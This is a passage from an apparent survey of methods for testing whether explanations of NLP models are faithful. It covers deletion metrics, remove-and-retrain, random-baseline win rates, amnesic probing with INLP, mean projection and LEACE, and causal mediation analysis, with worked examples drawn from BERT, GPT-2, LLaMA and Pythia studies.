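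LIBERTy measures a different effect from CEBaB. CEBaB's crowdworkers held the other aspects fixed, whereas in LIBERTy changing one concept can change others that depend on it, and the measured effect includes these indirect changes. Both measures are legitimate, but a researcher has to specify which one is meant. LIBERTy's effects are exact, but only for synthetic texts and relative to a causal model that the researchers invented.

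When Toker and colleagues changed a job candidate's race in a CV, the predictions of models they had trained on the data changed about as much as the causal model implied. The predictions of GPT-4o and some other large language models hardly changed in response to such demographic changes. The researchers suspect this is because developers later trained these models against bias.

A cheaper way to get rewrites is to prompt a language model to change one concept in a text and leave the confounding concepts alone, as Gat and colleagues did. This worked very well in their tests, but it needs a call to a large model for each explanation, so they also trained a system that looks for an existing text close to the counterfactual. With either approach, someone still has to check that nothing else changed. For example, a rewrite that makes a restaurant review more negative about the food may also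 make it more negative about the service.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Many explanations consist of a set of highlighted words. To test one, a researcher can remove the highlighted words and see how much the prediction suffers, or keep only those words and see how much of it survives. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these two checks into standard scores:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

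sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Here x is the full text, r is the set of highlighted words, x∖r is the text without them, and m(·)ⱼ is the probability the model gives to j, the label it predicted for the full text. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, since the model loses confidence when the words it relied on are removed. It should have low sufficiency, despite the name, because that score measures the confidence lost when only the highlighted words remain. A negative score means the model became more confident after the removal.

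Some methods score every word's importance instead of selecting a set of words. For these, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and average the results. They also report results for random scores. The table shows their results for film reviews and natural language inference. Attention scores are the model's own attention weights, and gradient scores measure how strongly a tiny change to a word's vector would change the output. LIME runs the model on many damaged copies of the text and fits a simple model to the outputs.

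| Source of the importance scores | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | Inference: comprehensiveness | Inference: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

The random row is the baseline for the others. Attention's comprehensiveness of 0.105 on the inference task is weak evidence of faithfulness, because random words score 0.081. On sufficiency, attention does worse than random words. LIME scores best almost everywhere, but perturbation-based scores may favour it because it also works by perturbing inputs. Lyu and colleagues consider this circularity the deepest problem with such scores.

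Researchers still use these measures. DeYoung and colleagues measured how much probability the predicted label lost, while Sun counts how often the label changes. In Sun's version, removing the most important words scores 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't, and keeping only those words scores 1 if the label stays the same. These scores are easier to interpret, but they ignore a drop in the label's probability from 0.99 to 0.55 if the label stays the same.

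### When either word would have been enough

Suppose the model gives these probabilities for the film review. The numbers are invented, but a model that needs only one clear sign of enthusiasm would behave like this.

| Text that the model sees | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Full review | 0.98 |
| "great" deleted | 0.96 |
| "love" deleted | 0.95 |
| Both deleted | 0.40 |
| Only "great" kept | 0.94 |
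| Only "love" kept | 0.93 |

Deleting both words lowers the probability by 0.58 and changes the label to neutral, but deleting either one alone changes the probability by only 0.02 or 0.03. The words are redundant causes, because each is enough to produce the label without the other. Someone who deletes one word at a time will therefore probably conclude that neither matters much. Lyu and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption behind such tests, that the parts of an input contribute independently.

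A small effect from deleting one word is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores that word. The evidence is even weaker for long texts, since a long enthusiastic review may contain dozens of words of praise, and removing any one of them will barely change the output.

The example also shows two meanings of "important". A feature is necessary for a prediction if the prediction fails without it, and sufficient if the prediction holds whatever happens to the rest of the input. "Great" is sufficient here, or nearly so, with a sufficiency score of only 0.98 − 0.94 = 0.04. It isn't necessary, since its comprehensiveness is 0.02. Suppose the model also labels "The film is not bad" as positive. Both "not" and "bad" are necessary and neither is sufficient, because without "not" the sentence is a complaint, and without "bad" it is a fragment that expresses no opinion.

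*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) defines both notions as probabilities over a set of altered inputs z that the researcher chooses:

probability of sufficiency = P(the model predicts y, given that z contains the factor)

probability of necessity = P(z contains the factor, given that the model predicts y)

Suppose the altered inputs are four equally likely versions of the film review: the full text, the text without "great", the text without "love", and the text without either. The model labels the first three positive. Both versions that contain "great" are labeled positive, so the word's probability of sufficiency is 1. Two of the three positive versions contain "great", so its probability of necessity is 2/3. The definition extends to sets of words, which count as present if at least one member is. All three positive versions contain "great" or "love", so the pair's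 probability of necessity is 1, and testing the pair identifies the cause that single deletions missed.

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) estimates a feature's necessity and sufficiency by trying to change the model's prediction. To measure necessity, the method may alter only that feature, and the score is the share of attempts that change the prediction. To measure sufficiency, it may alter anything except that feature, and the score is higher the more this restriction reduces the number of successful attempts.

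The distinction between necessity and sufficiency matters for classifiers that detect hate speech against particular groups. Such a classifier should arguably flag a text only if it mentions a group, but the mention alone should not be enough, because harmless remarks also mention groups. A single importance score can't distinguish a classifier that works this way from one that flags every mention. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) makes this argument and uses separate scores for necessity and sufficiency to explain why some classifiers react too strongly to mentions of such groups, and others too weakly.

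If testing single words is not enough, one could test every combination. The film review has seven words, and deleting or keeping each gives 2⁷ = 128 versions, which a computer can run quickly. A text of 100 words has about 10³⁰ versions, too many to test. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, therefore treat the problem as a search for the set of words with the best score. They gave every method the same computing budget on six text datasets. Only a local search they had designed consistently did better than trying random sets, while LIME and other popular methods did not.

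### Is it the missing word or the damaged text?

Without "great" and "love", the film review reads "This movie is. I it." The training data contained nothing like this, so the input is out-of-distribution, and the model's response may have little to do with how it handles ordinary reviews. The fall from 0.98 to 0.40 could mean that the model relied on the missing words, or that it responds erratically to broken sentences. This is the main objection to testing by removal. Lyu and colleagues think it is more serious for text than for images, because removing one word can ruin a sentence, while removing one pixel hardly changes a picture.

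In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018), a network classified ImageNet images with 76.68% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, were replaced with an average colour. New networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was therefore still there, and the original network failed because it had not been trained on such images.

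Their remedy is to remove and retrain (ROAR). An explanation method ranks the pixels of every training and test image by importance. The researcher replaces the top 10% with an average value, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The researcher then repeats these steps for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, with five training runs at each percentage. The faster accuracy falls, the better the method has identified the important pixels. Many popular methods did no better than a random ranking.

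The retrained network is not the one that needed explaining, as Hooker and colleagues concede. They argue that if accuracy still falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model too. This is reasonable for large drops, but we can conclude much less when accuracy doesn't drop. Suppose a sentiment model relies only on "great", and we delete "great" from every review and retrain. The new model can learn to use "love" instead and keep its accuracy, which would wrongly suggest that "great" never mattered. Redundancy can therefore make ROAR miss features the original model uses, just as it does with single deletions. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, which is one reason they remove features in stages.

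An artificial dataset that they built to support ROAR shows what the method really measures. Each example has sixteen features:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The label depends on whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of a are non-zero, so only four features depend on z, but all sixteen contain the noise η. Hooker and colleagues ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the twelve uninformative ones at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed these twelve. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed 75% of the features and started removing the informative ones. They count this as a success for ROAR because the bad ranking got a bad score.

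But a linear model trained on all sixteen features can get a less noisy estimate of z by using the other twelve. They contain the noise without the signal, so the model can subtract them from the informative features. If it does, removing them lowers its performance because it was using them, and the test without retraining correctly shows this. ROAR measures whether features are informative about the label, but a model can also depend on features that aren't.

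*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion by proving that processing an explanation without looking at the model can improve its ROAR score, even though this can't add information about the model. For example, when the importance maps of several methods were blurred on three image datasets, the retrained model's accuracy fell further, which ROAR counts as better, in 76 of 81 comparisons.

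The cause seems to be the shape of the removed area. A retrained network still scored 61.95% on pictures of birds with 90% of the pixels removed at random, but only 5.33% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neither pattern depends on what the network uses, but scattered pixels leave traces of the whole bird, while a rectangle can cover it completely.

Hase and colleagues reject the objection in its usual form. They point out that for a particular trained model, the cause of the drop is clear, because the output changed when some words were replaced. They worry instead that the size of the drop may depend on things that nobody expects an explanation to reflect. If BERT is trained to label single words as positive or negative and then tested by masking them, every input becomes the same blank, which appeared in none of the training examples for this task. The model's prediction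 for the blank then depends on its starting weights, the random seed and the training settings, and that prediction is used to calculate every word's importance score.

One proposal is to prepare the model for the test during training. Each batch also includes copies of the texts with most of the words removed at random, so that such inputs are no longer unusual for the model. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over the six datasets, and helped far more than choosing a better way of removing words. Unlike ROAR, this method lets a researcher test single predictions of the model that will be put into use, but only if the developer included these copies in its training.

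*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds the same idea into its definition of faithfulness. It counts importance scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of a chosen family of interventions and the model was trained on inputs altered in that way. By this standard, most deletion tests on existing models provide no evidence about faithfulness. That seems too strict, because when a model's confidence falls after a deletion, the deletion did cause the fall. Comparing the deletion with equally damaging edits can help to show how much of the fall any such edit would have caused.

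### Better than random words?

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare each explanation with random sets of words of the same size. Their test keeps the top 20% of the words according to an explanation, alters the rest, and measures how much of the prediction survives:

NSR(r) = (s(xᵣ) − s(∅)) / (s(x) − s(∅))

The score s is the model's score for its original prediction, xᵣ is the text with only the highlighted words r intact, and ∅ is an empty text. A value of 1 means the score did not drop, and 0 means it is no higher than with an empty text. The test then repeats the measurement for 50 random sets of words and reports the win rate, which is the share of these sets that the explanation beats. An explanation no better than chance has a win rate of about 50%.

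They illustrate this with a short film review that calls a movie "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive". The model's score is 0.78 for the full text and 0.50 for an empty one. If the explanation consists of "gorgeous" and "seductive", and the model's score for these words alone is 0.72, then NSR = (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) ≈ 0.79. If 46 of the 50 random sets do worse, the win rate is 92%.

They ran the test on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, four English datasets and two sources of importance scores, attention and gradients. With deletion as the edit, this gave 56 settings. In 18 of them the win rate was below 50%, so the explanation did worse than random words. Fourteen of these used gradients, which often gave the most importance to a function word at the start of the sentence, such as "a", rather than to the adjectives.

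Some of the 18 cases may be no worse than random. In nine, the win rate was between 45% and 50%, and the confidence intervals that Basu and Chakraborty give for a few settings extend up to 5.5 points either way. Other cases are clearly worse, such as GPT-2 with gradients on the inference task, where the win rate was 29.5%. Even if the close cases are treated as equal to random, a user who trusted these explanations without checking them would often have done as well by picking words at random.

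Raw scores such as comprehensiveness can hide this. In a separate comparison covering 120 settings, Basu and Chakraborty removed steps from models' written reasoning instead of words from texts. They counted comprehensiveness as good above 0.5 and a win rate as good above 55%. The two measures disagreed in 53 settings, and in 49 of those only comprehensiveness was good. One Llama model had a comprehensiveness of 0.86 on a sentiment task but a win rate of 20%. Its comprehensiveness was high because removing almost any step damaged its answers.

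DeYoung and colleagues, Hooker and colleagues, and Sun had already used random comparisons. The more original part of ICE is that it repeats the test with a second kind of edit, which fills the gaps with words from other texts in the dataset after screening out words that give away the label. The altered text keeps its length but is still nonsense. For attention scores, changing the edit moved the win rate across the 55% line in 5 of 28 settings. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on the inference task, where attention won 86.4% of the time under deletion and 42.6% with filled gaps. On long film reviews, the same model's win rate rose from 71.3% to 91.8%. For Qwen 2.5 on the inference task, the two results were 77.3% and 77.5%, and their agreement is much better evidence than either number alone.

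Masking would have been a poor choice for these models. In a small trial with 100 sentences, GPT-2's attention scores won 59.8% of the time under deletion but only about 13% under masking, probably because GPT-2 never learned what a blank means. The wording of the prompt also affects the win rate, which ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% for attention across five prompts that asked GPT-2 for the sentiment of the same kind of sentence.

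Removing equal amounts of an input can also damage it unequally. In the bird pictures, removing scattered pixels and removing a rectangle of the same total area had very different results. Something similar could happen with text if an explanation tends to keep whole phrases while random choice leaves isolated words. A set of random phrases of matching lengths would be a fairer comparison.

Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether explanations that people would prefer win more often. For three models on the inference task, they measured how much the highlighted words overlapped with the words that human annotators had marked as the reasons for the answer. The correlation between this overlap and the win rate was below 0.04 for every model. With about 400 examples per model, they would probably have detected a correlation of 0.14 or more, so agreement with people is at most a weak sign of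 faithfulness in these models.

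## Does behaviour change when a piece of information is removed from the model?

Editing the input cannot remove a property such as part of speech, because every word has one. Researchers can instead alter the model's internal representation of a word until a probe no longer detects the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed doing this and then measuring how well the model still does its task. If the model uses the property, it should do worse.

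Amnesic probing has six steps:

1. Train a probe on the representations at one layer, to confirm that they encode the property.
2. Alter the representations to remove the property.
3. Train a new probe on the altered representations, to confirm that it does no better than guessing the most common label.
4. Run the rest of the model on the altered representations and measure the change in its output.
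5. Run a random-direction control, which removes the same number of randomly chosen directions instead. Almost any alteration does some harm, so a fall in performance is evidence of use only if it is larger than the fall in the control.
6. Run a restoration check. Attach the correct label to each altered representation, retrain the layer that reads it, and see whether performance returns. If it doesn't, the alteration removed other things too.

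### Removing a direction

The removal method came from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, who named it iterative nullspace projection (INLP). A linear probe for a two-way property scores a representation h by how far it extends in some direction w. INLP trains such a probe and then subtracts that part of h:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Here h·w is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries), and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The new vector h̃ is at right angles to w, so the probe now gives every word the same score. All the vectors at right angles to w make up the probe's nullspace, and the formula moves each representation to the nearest point in it.

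In a hypothetical model whose representations have two numbers, two verbs lie at (1, 0) and (1, 4), and two nouns at (−1, 0) and (−1, −4). INLP typically uses a classifier that maximises the gap between the groups, which here gives w = (1, 0), because the first number is 1 for verbs and −1 for nouns. The projection sets the first number to zero, which moves the verbs to (0, 0) and (0, 4), and the nouns to (0, 0) and (0, −4).

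A new probe can still classify three of the four words correctly from the second number, so INLP runs again with w = (0, 1). Every word ends up at (0, 0), which removes the part of speech and all the other information in the two numbers.

Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, so more information survives the removal. But for a property with many values, INLP removes a direction for each value in every round, and it may need dozens of rounds.

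### What Elazar and colleagues found in BERT

The original experiments used BERT, which represents each word with 768 numbers at every layer. Elazar and colleagues removed six properties, one at a time, from the last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the main experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was 94% before anything was removed. The table gives percentages, except for the number of directions.

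| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal | After restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (grammatical role) | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
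| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Coarse part of speech passes both checks. Removing it cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. After restoration, accuracy was higher than at the start, but this was partly because of the retraining, since adding labels to an unaltered BERT and retraining it also raised accuracy by three or four points.

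BERT's mistakes also fit the idea that it had lost part-of-speech information. In a version of the experiment that masked the target word, its predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. Elazar and colleagues also looked at 12,700 places where the right answer was a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark. BERT predicted a noun or verb in 200 of them before the removal and in 3,982 afterwards.

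By contrast, removing information about phrase boundaries did not hurt word prediction at all, even though a probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the most common label. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was close to zero (0.085).

Elazar and colleagues caution that a property with no effect at the last layer may still affect predictions through earlier layers. When they masked the target word and removed information about phrase boundaries from other layers, accuracy fell, most sharply in the middle of the network (layers 5 and 7 for phrase starts, layer 6 for phrase ends), though the loss for phrase starts was small.

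Removing a property from an early layer is harder to interpret, because later layers can rebuild it. With the target word visible, Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from each of the first seven layers in turn. Probes on later layers still came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. A small change in behaviour after removal from an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property.

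### Smaller edits

INLP removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space to erase dependency labels. Removing the same number of random directions as a control left BERT with 12.3% accuracy, which was too low to show much difference between the two.

One response is to reverse the test and keep only the directions that the probes select. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) calls this mnestic probing, and checks whether performance recovers faster with these directions than with others. In a model for natural language inference, the directions for the correct answer restored performance at once. The paper also tested directions for monotonicity, which concerns whether a sentence stays true when a more general word replaces one of its words. These did not restore performance much faster than directions taken from the original representation.

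Another response is to remove the property with a smaller edit. INLP's classifier depends mainly on the words nearest the boundary between the groups, so each round can miss much of the difference between them. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, use the difference between the groups' means instead:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

They then apply the same projection formula once, a method they call mean projection. With more than two groups, it needs about one direction per group.

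Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed gender from a set of word vectors. Mean projection needed one projection to stop linear probes from detecting gender, while INLP needed 10 to 15. INLP also improved how well the vectors matched human judgements of word similarity (the correlation rose from 0.373 to 0.489), but adding random projections after mean projection produced the same improvement. INLP's extra rounds had therefore changed the vectors in ways unrelated to gender. A weakness of mean projection is that a few extreme points can pull a group's mean away from where most of the group lies.

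In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that if all the groups have the same mean, no linear probe can do better than a constant guess, and vice versa. A linear probe's average score for a group equals its score for the group's mean, so when the means are equal, the probe has no average difference to use. "Better" here refers to the kind of error measure that researchers normally minimise when they train a probe.

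Many edits make the means equal, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the representations least, measured by the average squared distance they move. For two groups, its formula reduces to

h̃ = h − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] d

where d is the difference between the groups' means, μ is the overall mean, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the representation vary together. Mean projection and LEACE both subtract some multiple of d. They differ in how they calculate the multiple, and LEACE takes the covariance into account. The table applies each method to the four imaginary words.

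| Word | Original | INLP, one round | INLP, two rounds | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verb | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.8, −0.4) | (0, −2) |
| Second verb | (1, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 0) | (−0.8, 0.4) | (0, 2) |
| First noun | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.8, 0.4) | (0, 2) |
| Second noun | (−1, −4) | (0, −4) | (0, 0) | (0.8, −0.4) | (0, −2) |
| Average squared movement | – | 1 | 9 | 8.2 | 5 |

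After mean projection or LEACE, the verbs and the nouns occupy the same two points, so no probe can separate them. Both methods preserve the difference between the two verbs, whereas two rounds of INLP remove it.

Real data are rarely this tidy, and LEACE does not guarantee complete removal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the means are equal on the data used to fit the edit, but not necessarily on new data. Equal means can also hide differences within subgroups. Suppose an edit leaves one number for each person: 3 for each of four female nurses, 0 for a male nurse, 8 for a female surgeon and 5 for each of four male surgeons. Women and men both average 4, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing about gender. But anyone who knows a person's profession can tell their gender from the number, and even the rule "below 4 means a woman" is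 right for eight of the ten people.

Non-linear probes can recover information that a linear edit leaves behind. After Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender dropped from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. A model's later layers may also be able to use the remaining information.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes removing non-linear information as largely an open problem. *MANCE* (Avitan, 2026) has since achieved better results by keeping altered representations close to the region that natural ones occupy. Belrose and colleagues suspect that blocking every non-linear way of reading the information will cause damage unless one knows in detail how the data was generated.

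### The 2025 re-run

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the six BERT experiments with all three removal methods. The table compares these results with the original ones. An unaltered BERT scores 94.12%. The last column is the accuracy after random removal minus the accuracy after targeted removal.

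| Property | Method | Directions removed | After targeted removal | After random removal | Extra damage from targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | INLP, original | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 5.26 |
| | INLP, re-run | 779 | 8.74 | 4.67 | −4.07 |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.49 | 93.98 | 14.49 |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.82 | 93.71 | 6.89 |
| Fine part of speech | INLP, original | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 44.16 |
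| | INLP, re-run | 765 | 14.60 | 4.86 | −9.74 |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.39 | 93.85 | 28.46 |
| | LEACE | 45 | 70.96 | 94.01 | 23.05 |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP, original | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 27.73 |
| | INLP, re-run | 240 | 72.95 | 90.21 | 17.26 |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.87 | 94.05 | 7.18 |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.18 | 93.95 | 3.77 |

In the re-run, random removal reduced accuracy more than INLP did for dependency labels and for fine part of speech, so for two of the three properties the original method gave no evidence that BERT used them. Without this random control, comparing the fourth column with 94.12 would make BERT seem to depend overwhelmingly on dependency labels, since removing them with INLP reduced its accuracy to less than 9% in both studies.

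These failures also don't show that BERT ignores the two properties, because the test compared a badly damaged representation with an almost certainly empty one. A BERT vector has only 768 numbers, so removing 779 random directions almost certainly leaves nothing. INLP's 779 directions overlapped, so removing them still left 110 of the data's 739 independent directions. Across the two studies, three tests removed more than 768 random directions, and BERT scored exactly 4.67% in all three, presumably because it gave the same answer every time.

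The result for fine part of speech also changed between the studies, mainly because INLP ran for longer. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the longer run to random factors such as the probes' starting weights. BERT scored 56% with 585 random directions removed and 5% with 765 removed. A researcher could therefore reach either study's conclusion, depending on when INLP stopped.

Mean projection and LEACE avoid this problem because they remove so little. Removing 41 random directions left accuracy at about 94%, while removing dependency labels by mean projection reduced it to 79.5%. Both methods lowered accuracy more than their controls did for all three properties, and did so again when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues masked the target word, which is a better test of prediction. With the word masked, removing fine part of speech with LEACE lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 37.6%, while the random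 control lowered it only to 56.6%.

LEACE did less damage than mean projection in every case, although new probes found about equally little of each property after either method. Some of the damage from mean projection therefore probably comes from something other than losing the property, and the LEACE figures are the better estimates. Even those may be too high, because the random control removes as many directions but changes the vectors less. For dependency labels, the average similarity between the original and altered vectors (where 1 means the same direction) was 0.83 after mean projection, 0.92 after LEACE and 0.97 after random removal. A control matched for the size of the change would be fairer.

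*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) still uses the random comparison, as part of a formal test. To pass, a targeted removal must raise the probability of ungrammatical sentences significantly more than random removals do, while hardly affecting well-formed sentences.

The smaller edits also did better on the restoration check. With dependency labels attached, accuracy returned to 96.8% after mean projection and 96.6% after LEACE, but only to 87.1% after INLP. This check is weaker evidence than it looks, because a label with 41 possible values doesn't contain enough information to identify one word among thousands. Most of INLP's recovery from 8.7% to 87.1% must have come from retraining the output layer to use what was left of the vector. Isolating the labels' contribution would require retraining the same layer without them.

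### Which conclusions survive

The evidence still supports the claim that parts of speech and dependency labels matter to BERT's word predictions, and for dependency labels and fine part of speech it is now better than in the original study. It does not support the original effect sizes. Removing coarse part of speech did 27.7 points of extra damage in the original study, but only 3.8 points with LEACE.

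At least one finding about where BERT uses part of speech also holds up. Elazar and colleagues found that, with the target word visible, removing coarse part of speech did the most harm at layer 11. Belrose and colleagues repeated the layer-by-layer test and also found the largest effect at layer 11 when they used LEACE, but at layer 6 when they used INLP.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not repeat the phrase-boundary experiments because the data were unavailable. INLP's main fault is that it tends to remove too much, which exaggerates effects. That matters less here, because removing 36 directions did not harm word prediction. Non-linear traces are also less of a concern, because the step from BERT's last layer to a word was linear in these experiments. The finding that BERT's last layer encodes phrase starts without needing them for word prediction is therefore still credible.

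The finding that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with importance is much less secure. It rests on six properties, and dependency labels lower the correlation more than any other, but INLP removed nearly the whole representation for them. Without dependency labels, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the accuracy lost is 0.6, though five properties are too few to establish that correlation either. The phrase-boundary result alone shows that a successful probe doesn't imply that the model uses the property.

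All of this concerns one model, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run of each experiment.

### When the property and the task overlap

Even a better removal method can change a model's answers when it removes a property the model never used, as *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows. Suppose a classifier decides whether someone is a surgeon by checking whether the first of two numbers is positive, and the second number records gender. If gender and profession are correlated in the data, a probe for gender may rely partly on the first number and find the direction w = (1, 2). Projecting out this direction moves a surgeon at (1, 3) to (−0.4, 0.2). The first number is now negative, so the classifier changes its answer.

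Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the gender number alone would give the probe perfect accuracy, and they name amnesic probing as an affected method. Mean projection and LEACE can have the same problem, because the average man and the average woman in such data also differ in profession. He and colleagues prove that when a binary task and a binary property are associated, removing linear information about the property from the data as a whole either destroys the linear signal for the task or leaves the property detectable among people with the same task label.

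A word's identity often reveals its part of speech, so it is hard to remove information about one without disturbing information about the other. The re-run supports the claim that the directions carrying part of speech affect BERT's output, but it does not show that BERT stores part of speech separately and uses that record. Elazar and colleagues doubt that models necessarily represent such properties separately.

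It is also unclear what a word with no part of speech would be. Toker and colleagues considered erasure ill-defined for properties such as gender or occupation, which can change value but can't be absent. They therefore used LEACE only on data about diseases, where a symptom can be absent. Swapping one value for another avoids this problem, but *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2025) found that both erasing and swapping involve a trade-off between changing a property thoroughly and leaving other properties unchanged.

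A removal that doesn't change the model's behaviour is also inconclusive. Barez and colleagues note that a model may have a redundant copy of the information or another way to reach the same answer.

### Every layer at once

Removing a property at every layer can stop later layers from rebuilding it. INLP damages the representations too much for this, but Belrose and colleagues did it with LEACE in LLaMA and Pythia, two families of models that predict the next word. They fitted the edit for the first layer, ran the altered states through that layer, fitted the next edit to the result, and repeated this through the last layer. The table shows how many bits per byte of text the models needed after linear part-of-speech information was removed. Lower is better, and the last column is the score for guessing from word frequencies alone.

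| Model | Unaltered | Random removal | LEACE | Frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues see this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. An older method that makes larger edits did more damage, raising LLaMA 7B's score to 3.24, so a researcher using only that method would have overestimated the effect.

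The Pythia 12B result suggests that LEACE can lead to an overestimate too. A model that had lost only its knowledge of parts of speech should still predict common words more often than rare ones, yet the altered Pythia 12B did worse than guessing from word frequencies. The edits probably pushed its internal states out of distribution.

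## How trustworthy are tests that alter a model's internal states?

When amnesic probing removes grammatical number from a model's representation of a subject noun, it leaves a state that no English sentence would produce, because every subject is singular or plural. Researchers can avoid this by changing the encoded number instead, for example from singular to plural. If the choice of verb changes too, the model seems to use the subject's number. This inference can fail if the edit also changes something else, or if it affects the output through a pathway the model does not normally use.

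### Two ways to make "boy" plural

BERT has to fill in the blank in "The boy with the keys ____ the door". The right verb is "locks", because "boy" is singular. The plural noun "keys" is closer to the blank but doesn't affect the verb's form.

A probe-guided edit is one way to swap grammatical number. AlterRep, for example, uses the same linear classifiers as INLP, the repeated projection method behind the original amnesic probing experiments. Suppose the state at the blank is (3, 2), and the classifier labels a state "singular" when its first coordinate is positive. INLP would set that coordinate to zero, giving (0, 2). AlterRep moves the state across the classifier's boundary by a distance the researcher chooses, for instance to (−3, 2), which the classifier labels "plural".

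Other methods train a small neural network as the probe and follow its gradient, which shows how to adjust each number in the state to make the probe output "plural". These methods (FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack) come from research on small input changes that cause classifiers to make errors.

Activation patching does without a probe:

1. Run BERT on "The boys with the keys ____ the door" and save one of its internal states, such as the output of one attention head.
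2. Run BERT on the sentence about one boy, but replace the same internal state with the saved one.
3. Let the rest of the network run, and check whether "lock" has become more probable than "locks".

Patching inserts a state that the model really computes for some sentence, whereas a probe-guided edit may create one that it never computes. But patching requires a matching pair of sentences, and it transfers everything that differs between them. Patching is informative when it replaces only part of what the model computes. BERT predicts the blank from the last layer's state at that position, so patching that whole state would just reproduce the answer for the plural sentence.

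### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of a change in the input into the part that passes through a chosen component and the part that does not. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a drug trial. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The aspirin is then a mediator. In a language model, the mediator might be a neuron or an attention head.

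They applied the idea to gender bias in GPT-2, a family of transformers that predict the next word. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. Call this ratio y, and let z be the state of the mediator. Three effects of changing "nurse" to "man" are then:

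total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1

direct effect = y(man, with z from "nurse") / y(nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, with z from "man") / y(nurse) − 1

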